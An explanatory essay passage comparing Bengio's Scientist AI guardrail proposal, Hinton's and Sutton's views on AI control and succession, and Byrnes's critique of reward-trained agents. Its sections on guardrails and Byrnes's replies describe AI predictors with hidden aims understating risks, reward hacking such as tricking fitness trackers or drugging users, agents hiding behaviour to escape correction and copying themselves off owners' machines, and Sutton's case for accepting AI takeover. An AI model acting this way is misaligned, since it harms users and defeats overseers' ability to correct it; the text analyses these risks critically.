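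The report's experts judged that AI systems at the time could not yet cause a lasting loss of control but were improving in the relevant skills. They made that judgement before the summer's incidents.

### How Scientist AI would work

Bengio's proposed solution is a system he calls Scientist AI, which would understand the world without having goals of its own. His non-profit, LawZero, exists mainly to build it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account.

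Today's models learn to continue human text, including text that is false or manipulative. LawZero would first relabel nearly all the training data as a record of what somebody said. For example, a Flat Earth Society claim about gravity would become a statement that the society made that claim in 2025. LawZero would treat only direct measurements, proven statements and the results of computations as facts.

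Developers then train a predictor to estimate how probable any statement is, given all those records. It has to compare rival explanations, and the best explanation for a false claim may be the speaker's motives. The predictor can therefore learn a lot about liars without learning to lie. During training, developers never reward it for the effects its answers have on the world. Bengio and his co-authors call this consequence-invariance, and it is the main reason they expect the predictor to have no goals.

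The finished predictor can serve as a guardrail for an ordinary AI agent. Before the agent acts, the predictor estimates the chance that the action will cause a harm people have defined in advance, and a separate, auditable program blocks the action if that chance is too high.

Suppose an agent that runs a hospital's computers proposes to install a software patch on every drug pump. The predictor estimates the probability that a patient will receive a dangerous dose as 0.1 per cent if the agent does nothing and 0.5 per cent if it installs the patch (these numbers are invented). A simple rule that blocks anything above 1 per cent would allow the patch.

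The 2026 design is stricter here, because it compares acting with not acting. It measures the rise in the log-odds of harm, where the odds are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm:

ln(0.005 / 0.995) − ln(0.001 / 0.999) ≈ 1.61

That is about a fivefold rise in the odds. If the hospital has decided to block any action that at least triples the odds (a log-odds rise of ln 3, or about 1.10), the program stops the patch. The agent then proposes trying the patch on one spare pump, for which the predictor gives a probability of 0.12 per cent. The log-odds rise by only 0.18, so the program allows the trial.

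In this example, the guardrail would approve each of ten steps as small as the trial, even though together they could raise the odds about sixfold if their effects multiplied. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit for the whole deployment, but they don't specify how to divide it among separate actions. They also assume that doing nothing is the safe choice, although it is often unsafe in a hospital.

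### Would it stay honest?

A predictor could defeat the scheme by understating risks in a way that served some hidden aim. The main theorem in the 2026 paper puts a ceiling on the chance that training produces such a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

The theorem defines R by grouping possible predictors according to how far their answers fall from the ideal ones. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply a group's share. With invented values of one in a billion for R and 1,000 for C, the chance would be at most one in a million.

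The proof takes only a few lines, but it is harder to show that R and C are small. Bengio and his co-authors argue that C is small because training contains no signal that favours dangerous predictors, and that R is small because a serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot damages the mental health of 100 users, and the guardrail misses 100 dangerous turns in each conversation. If each miss had a 1 per cent chance and the misses were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 1 in 10 to the power of 20,000.

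They offer that figure only as an illustration, and it depends almost entirely on assuming independence. A predictor that failed to recognise one style of manipulation might miss it in every conversation for the same reason. The theorem itself doesn't assume independence, but without that assumption it gives no value for R. They acknowledge that nobody can compute R or C directly in practice. Testers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors, but finding none wouldn't prove the claim.

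A goal-seeking process could also form inside the predictor without ever showing in its stated reasoning. The design makes the system state its reasoning explicitly and penalises explanations that don't support their conclusions. Bengio and his co-authors acknowledge that this solves only part of the problem, because a network may hold beliefs that it can't express in words. They argue that a hidden process would still have to make the many coordinated errors that they expect to be rare.

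### Mistakes, costs and the appeal of agents

The theorem covers hidden aims but not honest mistakes. Even a perfectly honest predictor may fail to flag a new danger if the data contain too little about it. The designers must also define the harm correctly, which the paper treats as a very difficult question of values and leaves unresolved.

Tests of similar guardrails give some reason for caution. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports experiments with models that forecast the consequences of an agent's actions, though LawZero's Scientist AI was not among them. Giving the forecasts more influence over the agent didn't steadily make it safer. Letting them constrain its actions helped in some settings, but the benefit varied between models, and the agent finished fewer tasks while using much more computing power. Scientist AI may forecast better than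 those models, but placing it alongside other checks that are at least partly independent of it, as *AI Safety* (2026) does, is a sensible precaution.

Customers want agents that get things done. Bengio answers that Scientist AI doesn't have to replace those agents, since it can supervise them, and that it could also speed up research by proposing explanations and experiments. But a company racing its competitors has a reason to set a high threshold for blocking actions or to leave the guardrail out. The competition that his own argument assumes could therefore undermine the remedy. In a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he paired the technical proposal with a call for regulation.

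### What LawZero has published and tested

By late 2026 LawZero had produced more theory than test results. Its formal paper of July 2026 leaves experiments to future work. LawZero has also released a non-technical overview and experiments on existing language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families. The researchers disturbed the models' internal signals while the models processed a sentence, then asked them which sentence had been affected. The models could easily identify it, often with perfect accuracy. The results bear on whether an AI could notice that it is in training, but they don't test Scientist AI. LawZero doesn't appear to have published a trial in which its guardrail stops a capable agent from doing harm.

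LawZero has been growing quickly. In June it had about 25 researchers and hoped to have about 70 by the end of the year (LawZero, 2026). In July the chipmaker Nvidia donated computing for training and evaluating the main components (LawZero, 2026). LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropists, and Bengio wrote in October that Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026), an enthusiastic article, gives 2027 as the target for showing the first working products.

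### Where Hinton differs

In December 2024 Hinton told BBC Radio 4 that AI had a 10 to 20 per cent chance of causing human extinction within 30 years, up from his earlier figure of 10 per cent. In another appearance that year he said his own estimate was above 50 per cent, and that he gave the lower range to account for people who disagreed with him. These figures, including the rise from 10 per cent, reflect his judgement rather than any measurement.

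Hinton also has a different idea of what safety would look like. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that people would not be able to keep much smarter machines submissive. The only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother. He proposed that developers try to give AI something like maternal instincts, so that it would care about people even after it surpassed them. He admitted he didn't know how to do this technically.

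Hinton's plan is close to the opposite of Bengio's. Bengio wants to remove goals from the most trusted system, and he warned in 2023 against making AI resemble humans. Hinton would give AI one goal, concern for people, and rely on it to last. An advantage of his idea is that people wouldn't have to restrain something cleverer than they are. But a mother also overrules her child for its own good, so an AI that cared for people as a mother does might still make decisions for them. It would also have to learn real care, not just the appearance of care that raters reward.

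Hinton hosted the lectures that bear his name in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026. *‘Sock puppets’* (Field, 2026) reports that he said there that superintelligence was closer than people had expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. The three-year warning in the headline came not from Hinton but from the lecturer, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes Christiano as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years".

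### What they ask of governments

In 2023 Bengio wanted governments to use national laws and treaties to ban autonomous AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. He thought rivals such as the United States and China might agree because a rogue AI would threaten them all. He rejected the idea of a world government that watches everyone, because it would probably use AI to keep itself in power.

In October 2025, both men signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Unlike the 2023 pause letter, which called for a pause measured in months, the statement tied the end of the ban to these conditions, and the ban would apply only to superintelligence.

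Hinton's signature is a little surprising, because he had said at the Vector dinner in February 2024 that nobody would stop AI development. He may have changed his mind, or he may think the demand is worth making even if governments are likely to refuse. He more often asks governments to make companies spend more on safety, which he told the BBC companies would not do without regulation. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, he, Bengio and other researchers proposed that large technology companies and public funders devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use.

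Bengio addressed the UN Security Council again on 23 September 2026, saying that companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but offer no convincing technical solution (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called for governments to license the most advanced AI. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also asked for international safeguards. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Britain backed a single set of global standards, while the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed any new global structure to constrain AI.

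Two weeks later, Bengio wrote in his open letter that he didn't expect enough regulation to arrive in time. He asked researchers who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies.

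## AI succession: Richard Sutton's argument and the replies to it

Richard Sutton, Amii's chief scientific advisor, agrees with Bengio and Hinton that machines will become far more intelligent than people, and he expects people to lose their leading place in the world as a result. Unlike them, he thinks people should accept this. In a 2023 talk called *AI succession* at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, he said, "I don't think we should fear succession." *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023), a paper on how people might resist losing power to AI, quotes that line and calls him a "particularly egregious" example of someone collaborating with the other side.

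Sutton explained his reasoning more fully in September 2025, in the last part of an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Richard Sutton*; Patel, 2025).

### The prediction

Sutton thinks succession is inevitable, for four reasons:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
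3. They won't stop at the human level, and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power.

Sutton counts "augmented humans" among the possible successors, so his prediction could come true without machines replacing humanity if people used technology to make themselves far more intelligent. Anyone who declined the technology might still lose out.

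He also told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly. He had been less cautious in a lecture in Singapore three months earlier, where he said that superintelligent agents would be an "unalloyed good" for the world, according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025).

### Why he welcomes it

People have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and Sutton thinks building an intelligent machine would be a triumph of that effort. He also takes what he calls the point of view of the universe, in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, and planets gave rise to life. Living things replicate, so parents can produce intelligent children without knowing how intelligence works. AI would begin an age of design, in which people understand the minds they make and those minds design others. Sutton thinks humanity should be proud of starting it.

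None of this follows from the prediction, since a person can believe that something is inevitable and still dread it. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) makes a similar forecast, in which companies and countries hand more and more decisions to AI agents because those that refuse lose to their competitors. But the paper predicts that competition will favour deceptive, power-seeking agents, and it describes the outcome as a danger.

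Sutton seems to recognise the gap. He told Patel that it is "our choice" whether to celebrate AIs as our offspring or be horrified by them. Patel, who accepted all four premises, answered that kinship wasn't enough, since the Nazis were human too and nobody would happily hand the future to them. Sutton replied that most people have never had much influence over who controls nuclear weapons or governments. He thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad", which makes him more open to change. Patel pointed out that a Russian in the 1900s could have said the same about the tsar and still wanted to know what kind of revolution was coming. Sutton's dissatisfaction with the present doesn't resolve that concern, because change could make things worse.

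Sutton's pride in the age of design also depends on people understanding what they build, and companies may reach superintelligence without that understanding. Sutton complained to Patel that language models are "so uncontrolled, so unknown". Bengio (2024) noted in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that engineers design how a system learns rather than how it behaves, and that what it learns is very hard to inspect. The kind of agent Sutton wants to build might have the same problem, because its designers would understand the learning method but the agent would discover everything else for itself.

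### Agents that learn from experience

Today's chatbots are first trained to imitate human writing. Sutton thinks this is the wrong place to start, because imitation gives a system no goal and so no way to tell a good action from a bad one. He wants an agent that keeps learning by reinforcement for as long as it runs. He told Patel that the reward is "arbitrary". In chess it is winning the game, and for a squirrel it may involve getting nuts.

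A reward that arrives only at the end of a long task is hard to learn from. Sutton's best-known answer is temporal-difference learning, in which the agent keeps updating a prediction of how well things will turn out. This prediction is called a value function. Suppose a chess program estimates that it has a 50 per cent chance of winning, then raises the estimate to 65 per cent after taking a bishop. The 15-point rise reinforces the capture immediately, before the game ends.

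In July 2026 Sutton and his colleague Khurram Javed left Keen Technologies, the AI company founded by the virtual-reality pioneer John Carmack, to start their own company, Oak Lab. Sutton called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" in the announcement, quoted in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026). The long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters (adjustable connections) that can learn and plan on 20 watts, about enough for a few light bulbs, according to *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (BetaKit, 2026). It would learn from events as they happen, without storing data to study again later. Sutton and Javed argue that the world is too big for any system to learn everything about it in advance.

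Six days after the announcement, Sutton was back at the Shanghai conference, where he described OaK ("options and knowledge"), a design for an agent that would set its own smaller problems and learn a skill for solving each one. Hu (2026) reports in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*, a Chinese report of the talk, that Sutton admitted nobody could build it yet and said human-level AI might take 5, 10 or even 20 years. In Singapore he had expected superintelligent agents to take several decades. The two forecasts are compatible, since the Shanghai one was for human-level AI. The Shanghai forecast also overlaps with the one Bengio gave the UN Security Council in 2025.

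Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of this kind of AI, agrees with Sutton that the most powerful systems will probably learn by reinforcement, but he thinks that makes them more dangerous. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025), he argues that a language model picks up some human decency from human writing. An agent trained on reward would learn that people dislike being hurt, but it wouldn't care unless its reward made it care. Without that, it would cooperate with people only as long as that served its goals.

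Byrnes was answering a paper that Sutton wrote with David Silver of Google DeepMind. Silver and Sutton suggest having a neural network combine measurements into a reward that fits the user's goal. For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The network then adjusts the mixture based on how satisfied the user says they are.

Byrnes replies that a capable agent could raise the step count by strapping the user's tracker to a paint shaker, or increase sleep by drugging the user. It could also force the user to report being satisfied, so user feedback wouldn't solve the problem. Today developers catch such behaviour, switch the agent off and change the reward. Byrnes expects this to work well until an agent can plan well enough to anticipate the correction and hide its behaviour.

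He adds that even a perfect reward might not be enough. An agent chooses between plans using its value function, which can be wrong about situations the agent has never met. The reward corrects the mistake only after the agent has carried out the plan, which is too late if the plan was to copy itself to a computer its owners don't control.

The paint shaker example is plausible because simpler agents already behave in similar ways. One program playing a boat-racing game learned to collect points by driving its burning boat in circles instead of finishing the course. Byrnes's argument that an agent would kill its users is a much bigger step. It depends on his claim that nobody has yet written a reward that produces real concern for people, though he thinks one probably exists. Silver has said that making the approach safe would take an enormous amount of research, so they disagree partly about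 whether to solve this problem before building the agents.

Sutton replied to Byrnes on X. In the Singapore lecture, less than two months later, he said that people were to blame for the dangers of AI, and that instead of changing AIs we should "change the world in which they live". He argued that people who grow up where cooperation is irrational don't cooperate, and he expects the same of machines. Byrnes had already answered a version of this argument, writing that if an agent cooperates because doing so benefits it in 95 per cent of situations, it has no reason to cooperate in the other 5 per cent.

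### Cooperation instead of control

Sutton distrusts many proposals for AI safety because he thinks they would concentrate power. "So many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control," he said in Singapore. He worries that whoever was in charge would become authoritarian or stifle useful work with rules. He calls cooperation "the source of all that is good in the world", and thinks that fear could make enemies of people and AIs who might have lived together peacefully. The Openmind Research Institute, which he co-founded in 2023, gives away all its research so that no country can control it.

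Sutton compared AI with human society at a conference in Toronto in 2023. According to Rifat, in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he said that people with different goals usually find ways to get along, so an AI's goals needn't match ours exactly. He also asked who would have the authority to choose those goals. He thought it would be wrong to keep powerful AI systems as slaves, and that some of them might be more like citizens than tools. He didn't want every system to have this freedom, and gave self-driving cars as an exception.

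People cooperate partly because nobody is strong enough to ignore everyone else, which weakens the comparison. Bengio wrote in 2024 that deals work only when neither side can be confident of defeating the other. Sutton's fourth premise, that the most intelligent agents will end up with the power, implies that this balance won't last. Several AIs might keep one another in check, but nothing would oblige them to include humans in the arrangement.

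Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who shared the stage with Sutton in Toronto, said that history has almost no examples of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. That seems too generous to humans, who have driven many animals to extinction, often by taking over their habitat. Byrnes points to the European conquest of the Americas, where Europeans profited more from killing or enslaving Native Americans and taking their land than they could have from trade. Their advantage was in technology rather than intelligence, but the example does show that the stronger side may see little value in an agreement. Byrnes also notes that working adults could take everything their frail, retired parents own, but mostly don't want to because they care about them.

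Central control isn't the only alternative to letting AI develop freely. Byrnes complains that Sutton seems to see just two options: building superintelligence as fast as possible or living under a permanent world dictatorship that forbids it. Countries have limited other technologies without a world government. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, for example, they phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

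AI would be harder to limit because software is easy to copy and hide. Bengio says a treaty needs a shared interest and a way to check compliance. He suggests monitoring the advanced chips used for training, which only a few companies can make, but admits this could fail if someone found a way to train AI with far less computing. A trillion-parameter agent that learned on 20 watts would be that kind of breakthrough, so if Oak Lab succeeds, it will make the outcome Sutton predicts harder to prevent.

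Sutton could also reasonably defend the word "inevitable" by saying that a treaty would have to hold forever, while his argument holds if even one group eventually breaks it. But even a twenty-year delay would be very valuable if researchers used it to learn how to make an AI care about people.

### Does power follow intelligence?

Bengio accepts part of Sutton's argument. According to Futurism's *Intelligence gives power. So who’s going to control that power?*, he told CNBC that "intelligence gives power". But he meant it as a warning about who would control that power.

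Among people, intelligence and power are only loosely connected. Presidents and generals have power because of their offices and armies, and few of them are the smartest people in their countries. But the difference in intelligence between a superintelligence and humans could be far larger than any difference among humans, so this is only weak evidence against Sutton's argument.

A better objection is that a system can be intelligent without pursuing anything. Bengio and colleagues distinguish intelligence from agency, the capacity to act on the world to achieve goals, and their Scientist AI is an attempt to build intelligence without agency. If it works, it will understand a great deal but have no goals that power would help it achieve. Sutton would probably deny that such a system is intelligent. He told Patel that having a goal is "the essence of intelligence", and that a system without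 one is merely behaving. That definition makes his fourth premise easier to defend, but the premise then no longer covers every powerful AI. A system without goals might still help people restrain the ones that have them.

Bengio has also replied to people who would be content to see AI replace humanity, though without naming Sutton. Sceptics often ask him why an AI would want to preserve itself. One answer he gave in 2024 is that a small minority who "would welcome AI overlords" could give it that goal. On this view, the danger hardly depends on whether harmful goals arise by accident, because one capable person could supply them on purpose. He calls these people a fringe but thinks they could have a lot of power.

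Sutton says he isn't arguing for human extinction, and Byrnes, one of his harshest critics, believes him. Byrnes thinks Sutton sees extinction as bad, but worth risking to avoid a world dictatorship. But anyone can use the research Sutton gives away, including someone who would welcome human extinction.

### Would they be worth it, and who agreed?

Some people who fear AI don't insist that biological humans last forever. *Unpicking Extinction*, a survey of opinions on the subject, puts the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky in this group. He worries that most possible AIs would fill the universe with things of no value. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has described an advanced civilisation that builds marvels but contains no conscious beings, so nothing in it can go well or badly for anyone.

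Sutton bases his account of cosmic progress on the ability to design. This is a serious difficulty for him, because a machine might design brilliantly without feeling anything. He may believe that any real intelligence would have experiences worth having, but he would need to argue for it.

The comparison with offspring is open to a similar doubt. A commenter on Byrnes's essay said he was happy to leave the future to the next generation only as long as it couldn't do anything irreversible. Until now, later generations have been able to repair most of their parents' mistakes, but if AI replaced humanity and the result was empty, nobody would be left to fix it.

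The people who would be replaced haven't agreed to it. Sutton told Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", which he called "a very important point", but this is difficult to reconcile with his prediction. A change that will happen whatever people want isn't voluntary in any ordinary sense. And if no organisation speaks for humanity, none can consent on its behalf, including the companies building AI. Sutton warned against feeling entitled to control the future because "we are here first", but people can reasonably object to losing control of their own lives without claiming the whole universe. *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism*, a reply to succession's supporters, similarly argues that people may defend themselves and keep their own goals without having to justify them in objective terms.

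Others think that consent matters less than the result. An essay in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, argues for handing difficult decisions to AIs that can reflect on moral questions, because they might avoid terrible mistakes that humans would make. It says that far more beings could lose their say if humans kept control. This argument depends on building AIs with good moral judgement, but Sutton's doesn't.

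### What Amii has said

Amii has done much to publicize Sutton's ideas. Patel recorded the interview in Amii's studio after the institute invited him to Edmonton. In *Richard Sutton's AI Week Keynote* (2022), Amii reported Sutton's argument that Alberta should aim to understand intelligence well enough "to create (or become) beings of greater intelligence". It also published his 2025 talk at its Upper Bound conference, *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design*. In both cases, Amii presented the ideas as Sutton's.

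Neither Amii nor its chief executive, Cam Linke, appears to have publicly endorsed or disputed succession. Linke interviewed Sutton in March 2025, after Sutton won the Turing Award. Amii's description of their conversation, *No Authorities in Science* (Sutton and Linke, 2025), mentions the history of reinforcement learning and the future of AI but not succession.
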